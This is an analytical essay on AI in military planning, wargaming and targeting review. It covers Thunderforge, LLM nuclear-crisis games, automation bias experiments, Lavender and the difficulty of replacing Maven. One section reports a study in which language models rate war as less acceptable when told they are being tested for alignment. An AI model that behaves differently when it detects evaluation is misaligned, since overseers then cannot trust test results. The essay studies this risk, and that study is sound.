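The main American programme for drafting large plans is Thunderforge. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that deals with Silicon Valley, chose Scale AI to lead the work, according to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025). Scale AI's partners were Microsoft and the defence company Anduril. The system was to help Indo-Pacific Command and European Command develop campaigns, allocate resources across a theatre and make strategic assessments. Defense One (2025) reported that it would use language models, AI-driven simulations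 and wargames played by software agents. According to Scale AI, Anduril was to connect the language models to its own simulation software.

Indo-Pacific Command soon tried the tools in Pacific Sentry, its annual exercise in which the headquarters staff faces a simulated enemy. In Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*, Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, described this as its first use of online AI tools for such an exercise. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the original plan was to extend Thunderforge across the US military if it met expectations.

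Its progress since then is less certain. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a Breaking Defense item about a new Scale AI e-book, reports that both commands were using the software by October 2026. (Indo-Pacific Command had by then gone back to its old name, Pacific Command, according to a guest on ChinaTalk's *WarTalk*.) The summary also gives the only performance figure in circulation. In independent tests, planning teams with the software completed mission analysis 36 percent faster than control groups, and their output was as good or better. The summary describes the organisation that ran the tests only as a leading one in defence research.

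In *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, Scale AI advertises a 36 percent cut in "strategic and operational planning time", but the original figure covered only mission analysis, the early step in which a staff works out what it has to do and with what forces. The staff then drafts courses of action, compares them and writes the orders. If mission analysis takes a quarter of the total time, finishing it in 36 percent less time shortens the whole process by 9 percent.

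Johns Hopkins APL's work is closer to research. APL says its GenWar Lab adapts commercial language models to its sponsors' problems. Besides GenWar Sim, the lab has a digital environment for tabletop exercises in which senior commanders and civilian leaders question AI advisers and face AI versions of adversary leaders. Edward White, who leads the project, said users could run hundreds of wargames in days and look for patterns in the results. The lab expected to open a dedicated building in 2026.

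APL is also developing classified versions of GenWar and of a second system, the Strategic AI Gaming Engine, for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, according to Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools*. These versions will use sensitive data about US adversaries to model their behaviour more precisely, NextGen Defense reported. In its public descriptions of the systems, APL does not name a combatant command that uses either one to plan operations.

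The US Naval War College ran a wargame called Global 21 for the commander of the Pacific Fleet. It was the largest in the college's history, with over 700 participants and nine days of 20 hours each. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, by Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, describes how simulation software helped umpires decide whether one side had found and tracked the other's ships. Separately, AI tools searched the game's records for findings, which staff compared with those of human analysts. The tools could struggle to recognise which player decisions mattered and to separate important events from background noise. The college also needed more computers, experts and space, so the software did not reduce the number of staff required.

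The Pentagon's AI strategy memo of January 2026 included a project for planning agents. The Army's III Armored Corps tested AI planning tools with British and Polish partners in an exercise it reported that October.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have mostly studied these models as players in war games. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and five co-authors found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts, which raised the worry that an AI adviser might recommend aggression. The same year Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. They also failed to reflect differences between opponents, which is a serious fault in software meant to imitate a particular enemy.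 The models in both studies are now several generations old.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a longer test run at King's College London. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each led one of two nuclear-armed states in a territorial crisis. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides moved at once. Each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models were given only descriptions of them, without numbers. To simulate accidents, the software occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and informed only that model.

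| Model | Games with use of tactical nuclear weapons | Games with a threat of strategic strikes | Games with all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (both accidents) | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. When one side made a move at the nuclear level, its opponent backed down only 25 percent of the time.

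GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between games with and without a deadline. Without a deadline, it was restrained and lost every match against the other models. When the scenario had a time limit, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won most of them. Payne concedes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the other differences. Even so, testing only without a deadline would have given a misleading picture of GPT-5.2.

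*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, published in War on the Rocks, describes a test by three wargamers in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. When the players set their own goals, they found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The wargamers then gave that side the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. The test had only three versions with a few runs each. It also let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so it is unclear whether the goals or the list explains the difference from Payne's results.

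Payne's paper contains some evidence that the script matters. In one set of scenarios, the instructions told the rising power that "this opportunity may not come again", and Claude cited that sentence as a reason to press its advantage. The instructions also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, which may explain some of the bravado in the models' reasoning when they played him. A human player would follow such cues too, but the cues make it hard to treat the escalation as a fixed trait of the model.

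### From a game to advice for a staff

The rate of nuclear use in Payne's games is a poor estimate of how often a planning tool would recommend something reckless. In the games, each model was in charge of a nuclear state and had victory conditions and a fixed list of options. Military staff who ask a model for three ways to reopen a port can reject all three, add other options or change the objective. Payne also used commercial models outside any military system, without the data and instructions that a headquarters would supply.

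The results are more directly relevant to using a model to play the enemy. Suppose a staff wants to know whether a naval blockade would make an opponent negotiate. If the model never concedes, every run will end in resistance, and the staff will conclude that blockades fail, even though the real opponent might give in after a week. A hundred more runs would make the staff more confident in that conclusion, but it would still be based on the model's behavior rather than the opponent's.

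Payne also found that the models usually predicted each other well, but several times they identified a danger and still forecast restraint. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats "may mask the actual transition to a strategic strike", but predicted another threat and lost to a nuclear attack that turn. Military staffs want a simulated adversary to forecast an opponent's next move, and these forecasts failed when the opponent broke with its past behaviour, which is when a warning would be most useful.

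Tests with real staff tasks give better evidence on planning. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a test at the US Army Command and General Staff College that set a traditional staff of 14 students against two students with AI agents. The task was again mission analysis, which instructors can check for missing facts and misread orders. The Air Force says that AI tools outperformed human planners in a battle management experiment, according to Rwizi in *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming? (Part 8)*. A team can do well in either kind of test and still choose a plan that fails when the enemy does something unexpected.

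### The problem of validating a simulation

When a truck is nominated as a target, analysts can check the nomination by taking another image, and after the strike they may find out whether the truck carried a missile. A plan is much harder to check, because the commander carries out only one course of action and nobody sees how the others would have turned out.

The staff learn little about the software's accuracy even from the plan that the commander does carry out. Suppose the software gives plan A a 70 percent chance of success and plan B 50 percent, and the commander chooses plan A and it fails. That doesn't show the software was wrong, since it gave plan A a 30 percent chance of failure. To distinguish a true success rate of 70 percent from one of 50 percent with the confidence scientists usually require, the staff would need results from about 37 comparable operations. Artillery crews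 may collect that many results in an afternoon on a range, but no commander fights that many comparable campaigns.

Analysts can test a combat simulation by entering the forces from a past battle and checking whether the simulated losses roughly match the real ones. This test is weaker for a language model, because the model was probably trained on accounts of the battle and may be repeating the result instead of predicting it.

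The wording of the request is another source of error. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios combined high or low values of five facts about the war, such as the probability of success and the number of civilian victims, and each model judged every scenario ten times. When he repeated the experiment with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start, average willingness fell from about 21 to 7.

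The sentence also changed which facts affected willingness most. On a standardised scale, a high probability of success raised willingness by 1.14 without the sentence and 0.79 with it. A high number of civilian victims lowered willingness by 0.81 without the sentence and 0.88 with it. By these averages, willingness without the sentence is 0.33 higher for a plan that would probably succeed but kill many civilians than for a safer plan that would probably fail. With the sentence, it is 0.09 lower for the deadlier plan. This second gap is too small to be sure of for the models as a group, but the main factor switched from success to civilian victims in nine of the 20 models and switched the other way in none.

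Chupilkin asked about starting a war, not ranking plans for a staff, and a real prompt would contain far more detail. His result is still a problem for anyone who tests a planning tool before buying it, because a model that can detect a test may rank plans differently in testing than in use.

Repeating the same question does not remove such a bias, because every copy of a model shares it. The War on the Rocks wargamers propose comparing models from different companies, varying the instructions and calibrating the players against evidence from outside the models. A staff could easily do part of this by rewording the request. If the preferred plan changes, the ranking is weak evidence of the plans' quality.

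Simulated events can also be mistaken for real ones. In 1979 the headquarters of the North American air defence command sent out a recorded attack scenario by mistake, and American fighters took off in response to missiles that did not exist. Staff found the error in under six minutes. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes how AI tools could repeat the mistake in a way that is harder to notice, though no such accident involving AI is on record. One assistant summarises an invented strike from an exercise, another puts the summary in a briefing without the exercise label, and a third retrieves the briefing and proposes a response. An officer then sees three reports that agree only because they share a source, like the detector and the database in the fuel lorry example.

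### Staffs already plan on untested assumptions

Defenders of these tools can fairly reply that human planning is no better tested. Human staffs guess at enemy intentions and rarely find out whether a plan they rejected would have worked. The War on the Rocks wargamers want AI judged against human players, not perfection. They found that most of the self-described analytic wargames they reviewed had too few controls or lacked a check on whether the results were statistically significant. Wargaming Weekly reported that one Army air defence unit built its own AI tool after noticing that its planning wargames, which did not yet involve AI, produced unrealistic casualty figures.

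More runs can expose such an assumption if somebody varies it. In the radar example, a staff that tried only the 50 percent figure would think the attack nearly certain to succeed. If they also tried 20 percent, they would see that the plan depends on the enemy's defences. They could then send a drone to learn more about those defences, or fire eight missiles instead of four, which would raise the chance of success at the 20 percent figure to 83 percent.

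Asking a language model for more plans does not reliably produce plans with different assumptions. Ten courses of action from one model may look varied but all assume that a neighbouring country will keep its airspace open. The planner has to work out what the plans have in common, which takes perhaps an hour, and then ask what happens without that assumption. A faster tool may not leave her enough time to do this. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes software meant to work that quickly.

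## Whether the people who approve targets can check them

Software can give a commander new target options within seconds, but a person still makes the decision, and the Pentagon relies on that when it publicly defends its AI tools. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in spring 2026. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that the law holds commanders responsible for their strikes but sets no explicit limits on where in the targeting cycle they may use AI. A commander's approval therefore establishes who is responsible, but it doesn't show that he could have found a mistake. A witness told Congress, in a hearing that Oliverio covered, that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control".

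### What a check requires

Suppose an officer has to approve an attack on a missile launcher parked near a town. To check the nomination, she needs time, access to the images and reports behind it, the competence to judge them, and the authority to refuse. Having more of one doesn't make up for lacking another. With only a written summary, she can't check the evidence even if she has an hour. Access to every image doesn't help if she has never learned to tell a launcher from a lorry, because she still has to rely on the software's identification.

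Research on civilian AI has produced a similar list. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts four conditions from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. An overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own conduct, and the motivation to do the job properly. The third condition covers fatigue, which matters in a headquarters that has been at war for five weeks.

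Faas and colleagues also watched 12 people try to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. The participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer but found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to work out where the AI was weak or to concentrate on borderline cases. The stakes in grading are lower than in targeting, but a targeting staff with too many nominations faces the same choice between glancing at all of them and examining some properly.

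In the Minab school strike, the main problem seems to have been access to evidence. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes how the US normally reviews targets selected in advance. Military lawyers scrutinise Centcom's target list, which has grown over decades, and reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Former military leaders described this as common practice, so it is not a record of what happened at Minab, but it suggests the reviewers had much more than a few seconds to check the target.

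The strike nevertheless hit an elementary school. Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children were killed, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120. According to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarised, investigators found that the military had missed an intelligence analyst's note saying the site was a school, and that some of its systems did not share data. More time doesn't help a reviewer who hasn't seen such a note. Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI, and no public evidence shows that software chose the school.

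An officer's authority to refuse a target depends on the rules of the headquarters as well as on her rank. She has real authority if she may reject a nomination because the evidence is thin, but if she has to prove that the target is wrong, she will approve most of the doubtful ones. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures could even instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Officers who followed those procedures would make the same errors as people who trust the algorithm too much, even if they didn't trust it too much themselves.

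### Relying on a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is trusting a machine more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on the machine's wrong advice. For example, an officer might approve a strike on a vehicle labelled as a launcher when the image plainly shows a lorry carrying pipes. It also leads to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The officer might see no blue outline around a building, assume it is not protected and never check whether a clinic has opened there.

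Errors of omission are harder to notice because there is no bad recommendation to examine afterwards. They also become more likely as staff stop searching the images themselves. An analyst who looks only inside the detector's yellow boxes will miss every launcher it failed to mark.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two Patriot air defence missile accidents that killed three people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The system's automated tracking failed, as did its equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy missiles, and the operators' established practice was to default to the automated settings. The accidents therefore came from technical faults combined with the organisation's earlier decision about how far to trust the system.

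Algorithm aversion is the opposite error: rejecting a machine's output even though it is more reliable than the alternative. The standard military example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

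The official investigation found that the ship's recordings showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. Some of them had probably misread or misheard the data rather than rejected it, so this was not purely a case of distrust. The crew fired even though the correct information was on board. A rule telling officers to be sceptical of software would not have saved the airliner, and might make another such accident more likely.

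### Two experiments on identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn measured how readily people change their minds on a machine's advice. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Sweden, Japan, China and Russia. The samples were representative, except that those in China and Russia covered only urban adults.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had either 10 or 7 seconds to look at an aircraft with some of its features hidden. They gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The researchers randomised whether the advice was correct. In a control condition,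 participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

Overall, participants changed 23 percent of the answers on which they received advice. The main finding is that this rate varied with a person's background in AI, which the researchers measured through quiz questions, exposure to news about AI, and experience with programming and AI products. The table gives the estimated chance that someone changed an answer after advice from an algorithm.

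| Measure of AI background | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People who knew a little about AI deferred to it most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. Other influences were smaller. People were 3.5 percentage points more likely to change an answer after AI advice in harder rounds, and 1.7 points more likely when the algorithm was described as extensively tested. Those who had seen during practice that they were good at the task were slightly less likely to change, by about one point for each additional correct answer.

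These figures measure how often people changed their answers to follow the algorithm's advice, so someone who corrected a wrong answer counts the same as someone who gave up a right one. The right-hand column is the least certain because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants got both quiz questions right. The estimate for the most knowledgeable people therefore depends on those few respondents and the shape of the fitted curve.

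The later study by Kahn and colleagues comes closer to measuring mistakes. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked at the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a careful participant could confirm the right answer from the picture.

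| Result | West Point cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds in which they switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated rate of such switches when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds coded as rejecting correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets fell for wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The 3.9 and 9.0 percent are shares of all the rounds analysed, including those with good advice, so they understate how often wrong advice misled people. The fourth row covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for AI background, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public, so the gap is unlikely to be chance.

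The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested and 4.6 percent of the time when it was still in testing. The matched public changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases, 11.7 and 11.4 percent. On balance, the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public agreed.

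Kahn and colleagues conclude from the last row of the table that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. This is doubtful because they counted a participant as following the advice only if he changed his answer. A cadet who correctly identified the aircraft, learned that the algorithm agreed and kept his answer would count as having rejected good advice.

The number of rounds suggests that agreement with the AI was often counted as rejection. Each of the 236 cadets did five easier rounds, and about four in nine of those included AI advice, or roughly 524 in total. The analysis covers 516, so it can't have left out many rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. Since the cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, most of their 229 supposed rejections were probably cases of agreement. The comparison of automation bias is sounder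 because it counts only people who switched to a wrong answer.

It is also unclear why the cadets did better. West Point teaches them about AI and about decisions in combat, but neither AI background nor trust in AI predicted who was misled by wrong advice after the researchers adjusted for the other factors. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that background matters. The cadets may have taken more care, or been more used to tests. They were volunteers from one course, 45 percent of those invited, and earned a little course credit for a survey that took about 12 minutes. The public sample came from nine countries and had answered three years earlier.

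Neither experiment is strong evidence of how a tired major would behave during a missile attack. The participants knew they were risking nothing, and they had no rank to worry about and no superior waiting for an answer. The experiments also could not measure errors of omission, because every participant looked at every aircraft.

The order of events may matter even more. Participants gave their own answer before they received advice, so they had an independent judgement to defend. An analyst using Maven usually sees the image with the yellow box already on it, so she never finds out what she would have thought without the box. The experiments may therefore understate how strongly it influences her. A headquarters could copy the experiments' order by showing a reviewer the bare image first, but it would lose some of the speed it bought the software for.

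Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that people tend to accept AI recommendations "without corroborating that evidence". The experiments don't support this as a general rule, since even members of the public usually kept their answers when the algorithm was wrong. But those participants had all the evidence they needed in a single picture. A reviewer who has to open three databases to corroborate a target may well accept the recommendation without checking it, as Khlaaf expects.

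### Why a more accurate tool can be harder to check

Automation bias may not become less of a problem as the software improves. In a review of the research, cited by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera report that people made significantly more automation bias errors with automation that was constantly highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Users stay alert when a tool is erratic, but if it has been right 200 times in a row, checking the next output feels like a waste of time, and the check usually finds no error.

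Less careful review can therefore reduce or even reverse the benefit of a more accurate detector. Suppose a detector nominates 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and wary reviewers catch 80 of the errors. The commander attacks 20 wrong targets. A better version makes only 30 errors, but its reviewers have grown used to good results and catch only 6, so the commander attacks 24 wrong targets. The numbers are invented, and a modest loss of vigilance would still leave the better detector ahead; for example, if its reviewers caught half of the 30 errors, only 15 would remain.

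A commander who sees only the detector's accuracy will think the new version much safer. To find out whether it is safer, the staff would have to measure how many errors the reviewers catch, for example by adding known false targets to training exercises. Armed forces publish few accuracy figures, and those cover only the software.

### How many minutes each target gets

The time available to check each target depends on the number of targets and the number of reviewers. If each of 1,000 targets needs 30 minutes of review, the work takes 500 hours. Twenty reviewers working one eight-hour shift each provide 160 hours, or 9.6 minutes per target. A full review of every target in that shift would require 63 reviewers.

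The 1,000 targets match the number that US forces struck on the first day of the Iran war, and the 20 people match the size of the Maven cell in the XVIII Airborne Corps's exercises. The half hour is an assumption. A reviewer might spend 5 minutes studying the latest image, 10 tracing the supporting reports to their sources, 10 looking for civilians nearby and 5 recording the decision. In 9.6 minutes, she can look at the image and record her approval, but she can't also trace the reports or check properly for civilians.

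The calculation also assumes that one person reviews each target, that reviewers do nothing else during their shift and take no breaks, and that all the targets are new that day. The last two columns of the table show how much the answer changes with the workload.

| Reviewers | Targets needing review that day | Checks per target | Minutes per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 1 | 9.6 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 2 | 4.8 |
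| 63 | 1,000 | 1 | 30 |
| 20 | 200 | 1 | 48 |

The last row may be closest to what happened on the first day in Iran. General Caine said the opening salvos hit preplanned targets, so staff could have reviewed most of them weeks earlier. If 800 of the 1,000 targets needed no new review, 20 people would have had 48 minutes for each of the other 200. But records go out of date, so even a preplanned target needs a quick look at a recent image. The Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed the targets or how long they took.

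Averages also hide the hardest cases. Over 38 days, US forces struck about 4,000 targets that emerged when aircraft were already in the air, or about 105 a day. Twenty reviewers could in theory spend an hour and a half on each. But a launcher that has left its tunnel may be back inside in ten minutes, and spare time earlier or later in the day doesn't extend that window. More staff would let a headquarters handle several launchers at once, but wouldn't give anyone longer to look at each one. According to Angelo, Craig Jones, a scholar of military lawyers, told the Guardian that AI now recommends targets faster in some ways than "the speed of thought". For a moving launcher, though, the enemy mostly sets the deadline. Faster software can then help the reviewer if it finds the launcher with eight minutes left instead of two and the headquarters lets her use that time.

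### Gospel and Lavender

The fiercest dispute about review times concerns two Israeli systems used in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender assesses people. According to journalists, the army trained Lavender on data about known militants. The system looks for similar traits in data about other residents of Gaza and scores how likely each person is to belong to an armed group. Staff choose a cut-off score, and everyone above it becomes a possible target.

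In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an outlet run by Israelis and Palestinians, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. He relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. Abraham also reported that the army knew from a sample that about 10 percent of Lavender's identifications were wrong.

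The army denied this account. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the legal definition. Neither the rules nor the officers' recollections establish what every unit did in practice, including how long it spent examining each target. The army has not released records that would let outsiders compare its account with the officers'.

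Later reporting focused less on how long reviews took and more on the standard of proof. Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation by Elizabeth Dwoskin, write that the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that human commanders were willing to accept. But they make this judgement briefly, in a footnote that sets aside the wider controversy. The question is still disputed, and an officer's account of his own work is hard to dismiss.

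Both explanations can be true, and the accepted error rate may well have mattered more. If 10 percent of 37,000 identifications were wrong, the list wrongly included 3,700 people. A reviewer who only confirms that the target is a man will remove almost none of them. A reviewer with half an hour might find that the evidence against someone is weak, but if the rules accept a one-in-ten chance of error, he may not be entitled to refuse the target on that basis.

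The cut-off also determines how many names the reviewers must check. Suppose a strict cut-off produced 10,000 names with an error rate of 5 percent, or 500 mistakes. Lowering it to include all 37,000 names would add 3,200 mistakes and nearly quadruple the number of cases. Twenty reviewers working eight-hour shifts would need about 116 days to check the longer list at 30 minutes per name, but could finish early on the second day at 20 seconds per name. A commander who lowers the cut-off during a war without adding reviewers has in effect decided that they will check each name less carefully, even if he never gives that order.

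So a person made the most important decision about Lavender's targets, but may have made it once, for thousands of people, before any reviewer opened a file. An inquiry that examines only how long the last officer looked at the screen would overlook the person who made that decision.

### When an analyst asks for confirmation

In all these cases a person responds to a machine's suggestion, but with a language model the suggestion can come from the person. Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google Cloud, became CENTCOM's first adviser on AI in April 2023 (CENTCOM, *U.S. Central Command Hires Former Google AI Cloud Director Dr. Andrew Moore*, 2023). In an interview published in November 2026, he described how an analyst might use AI to mislead himself.

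The analyst suspects a house in a civilian area and thinks a black pickup parked nearby has a military connection. He asks the AI for evidence that he is right. Within seconds he has 15,000 supporting items, but the house may still be the wrong one. This version comes from a Persian summary by Young Journalists Club, a news agency belonging to Iran's state broadcaster, which has good reason to emphasize American mistakes. Moore's point does not depend on the source, because anyone can check the reasoning.

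The AI doesn't have to invent evidence to do what the analyst asked, which was to collect whatever fits the theory and leave out the rest. Constant surveillance of a city will record thousands of images of black pickups, phone calls near the house and visitors whose cousins know a suspect, so the AI would find similar evidence about an ordinary house.

Evidence helps only if it turns up more often when the theory is true than when it is false. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 suspicious houses are military sites. The AI finds plenty of supporting items for 99 of those 100, but also for 855 of the 900 ordinary houses. Of the 954 houses with plenty of supporting items, 99 are military, or 10.4 percent, compared with 10 percent before the search. The analyst feels certain about a house even though the search has barely changed the probability that it is a military site.

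A single piece of stronger evidence would be far more useful. Suppose a drone films men unloading rockets, or what look like rockets, at 30 of the military houses and 9 of the ordinary ones. A house where this happens has a 77 percent chance of being a military site (30 out of 39). That is still too low for many commanders, but it comes from one item instead of 15,000. To find such evidence, the analyst could ask the AI what he would expect to see if the house were ordinary, and then check for it.

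People made this mistake long before language models. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, attributes two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan to confirmation bias, the habit of reading facts to suit one's beliefs. In both, operators took ambiguous information as proof of a legitimate target. But an analyst searching by hand might have collected a dozen items over a day, and could have come across something that didn't fit. With the AI, he gets a one-sided file at once, and to a superior it looks like months of work.

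One such file nearly led to a US military operation during the Iran war. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article, describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring and claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning an operation. According to a summary by the Slovenian news site 24ur, the plan was to intercept the ship, and aircraft and a boarding party were standing by.

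The report came from an analyst in special operations command, who had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified data and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, a format officers are used to trusting, and sent it out. One of CNN's sources called the report completely false and said it had nearly started a war.

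Officials found the error only when they looked more closely shortly before the operation. They were able to recognise it and had the authority to stop. But the document looked like every other intelligence report, and until then they had no sign that a chatbot had drawn the conclusion. A line at the top saying so would have given the first officer who read it a reason to check the manifest.

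## How a tool becomes hard to remove

After a near miss like the false report about the Chinese ship, a command might well want to take chatbots away from its analysts. How hard that would be depends on what the staff have built around the tool. They build most of it through small decisions that make sense at the time. For example, an officer automates a report because it saves her an hour, and a colleague stops keeping the spreadsheet that the report replaced. War speeds this up, because staff have urgent problems and little time to ask how hard each shortcut will be to undo.

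### Two weeks at Transportation Command

US Transportation Command (Transcom) is the best-documented example. Defense Daily's *Maven Makes Its Way Into U.S. Transportation Command* (2025) described how General Randall Reed, the new commander, and his operations directorate had pushed for Maven, which the command had only recently started using. Transcom's data scientists worked in a separate building from the operators until the Iran war began in February 2026, when the command's leaders moved them onto the operations floor. Screens there showed force movements and Iranian counterattacks as they happened.

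Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, told Vincent that he gave the specialists 24 hours to turn each problem into a working prototype, which they then improved using the operators' comments. They made about 33 tools this way in the first two weeks. One helped the command's political adviser handle a large number of State Department cables by searching hundreds of pages for news about bases, overflight rights and threats to supply routes, and writing summaries. The Vanguard USA listed others that filled gaps in data on fuel and the condition of aircraft and boats. In April Reed told DefenseScoop (2026) that the war's disruption was helping the command expand its use of such technology.

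About half of the tools were still in use by the autumn, and staff had dropped the rest within about eight months. Some of the dropped tools may have been merged into others or met a need that lasted only a few weeks. Either way, individual tools seem easy to drop once they stop being useful. The surviving ones may be harder to remove because people outside the command now rely on them. Staff used to send slides and emails, but Transcom's data feeds now appear on the Centcom commander's dashboard through shared links. If Transcom shut down a feed, a figure would disappear from a screen in another headquarters, and the staff there might not know who had produced it.

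All of these tools run in Maven, so removing it would remove them all. Samuelson said the command had chosen Maven for its ontology, Palantir's name for the layer that links data records to the real aircraft, bases and cargo they describe. He said "there's not much else, at least right now, on the market" that compares. He was describing his own programme, and The Vanguard USA found no second report of the number of tools.

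### Workflows and agents written for one model

A workflow built on a language model contains prompts that somebody has adjusted until the output was usable, and another model will respond to them differently. Suppose one step asks the model to list the ship names in a report, separated by commas, and the next step looks up each name. If a new model writes a full sentence instead, the lookup fails and somebody notices. But if it leaves one ship in fifty out of a correctly formatted list, the lookup still runs, and the staff may not find out for weeks. They therefore have to retest each workflow to replace a model safely.

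Maven contains many prompts and workflows that developers built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to a Reuters report in Military Times. One source said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software to use another model. Developers elsewhere in the Pentagon feared losing agents they had made to sift large amounts of data. The report does not distinguish between using Claude to write a program and needing Claude to run it. A program that Claude Code wrote will keep working without Claude unless it sends requests to the model.

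The Pentagon gave its staff a tool called Agent Builder at the beginning of March 2026, and they made about 8,000 AI agents in the first 48 hours and 20,000 in two weeks, according to GovConWire. By mid-May the Pentagon's AI portal had over 60,000, according to Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) to a House subcommittee. Many write memos or sort emails, and their owners could manage without them, but others are closer to combat. The Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) plans to deploy its first targeting agents with the command responsible for the Pacific within a year of starting that project, according to a timeline on its website.

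If half of the 60,000 agents are in regular use and each takes an hour to test on a new model, testing them all would take 30,000 hours, or a year's work for 15 people. If the people who made the agents test their own, most would spend an hour or two. That is a small burden as long as they are still in their posts and remember what the agents were supposed to do. But military staff change posts every few years, so many agents will soon belong to someone who did not write them.

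Training can add new tools as well as teach staff to use existing ones. Agile Defense (2026), a contractor, announced a $100 million agreement in July to place instructors inside the headquarters that defends North American airspace. The instructors teach staff to use Maven and build workflows with them during live missions.

### Security approval for the replacement

Software needs an authorisation to operate before it may run on a military network. Reviewers approve a system in a particular configuration, so putting a new model into it can require a new approval. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

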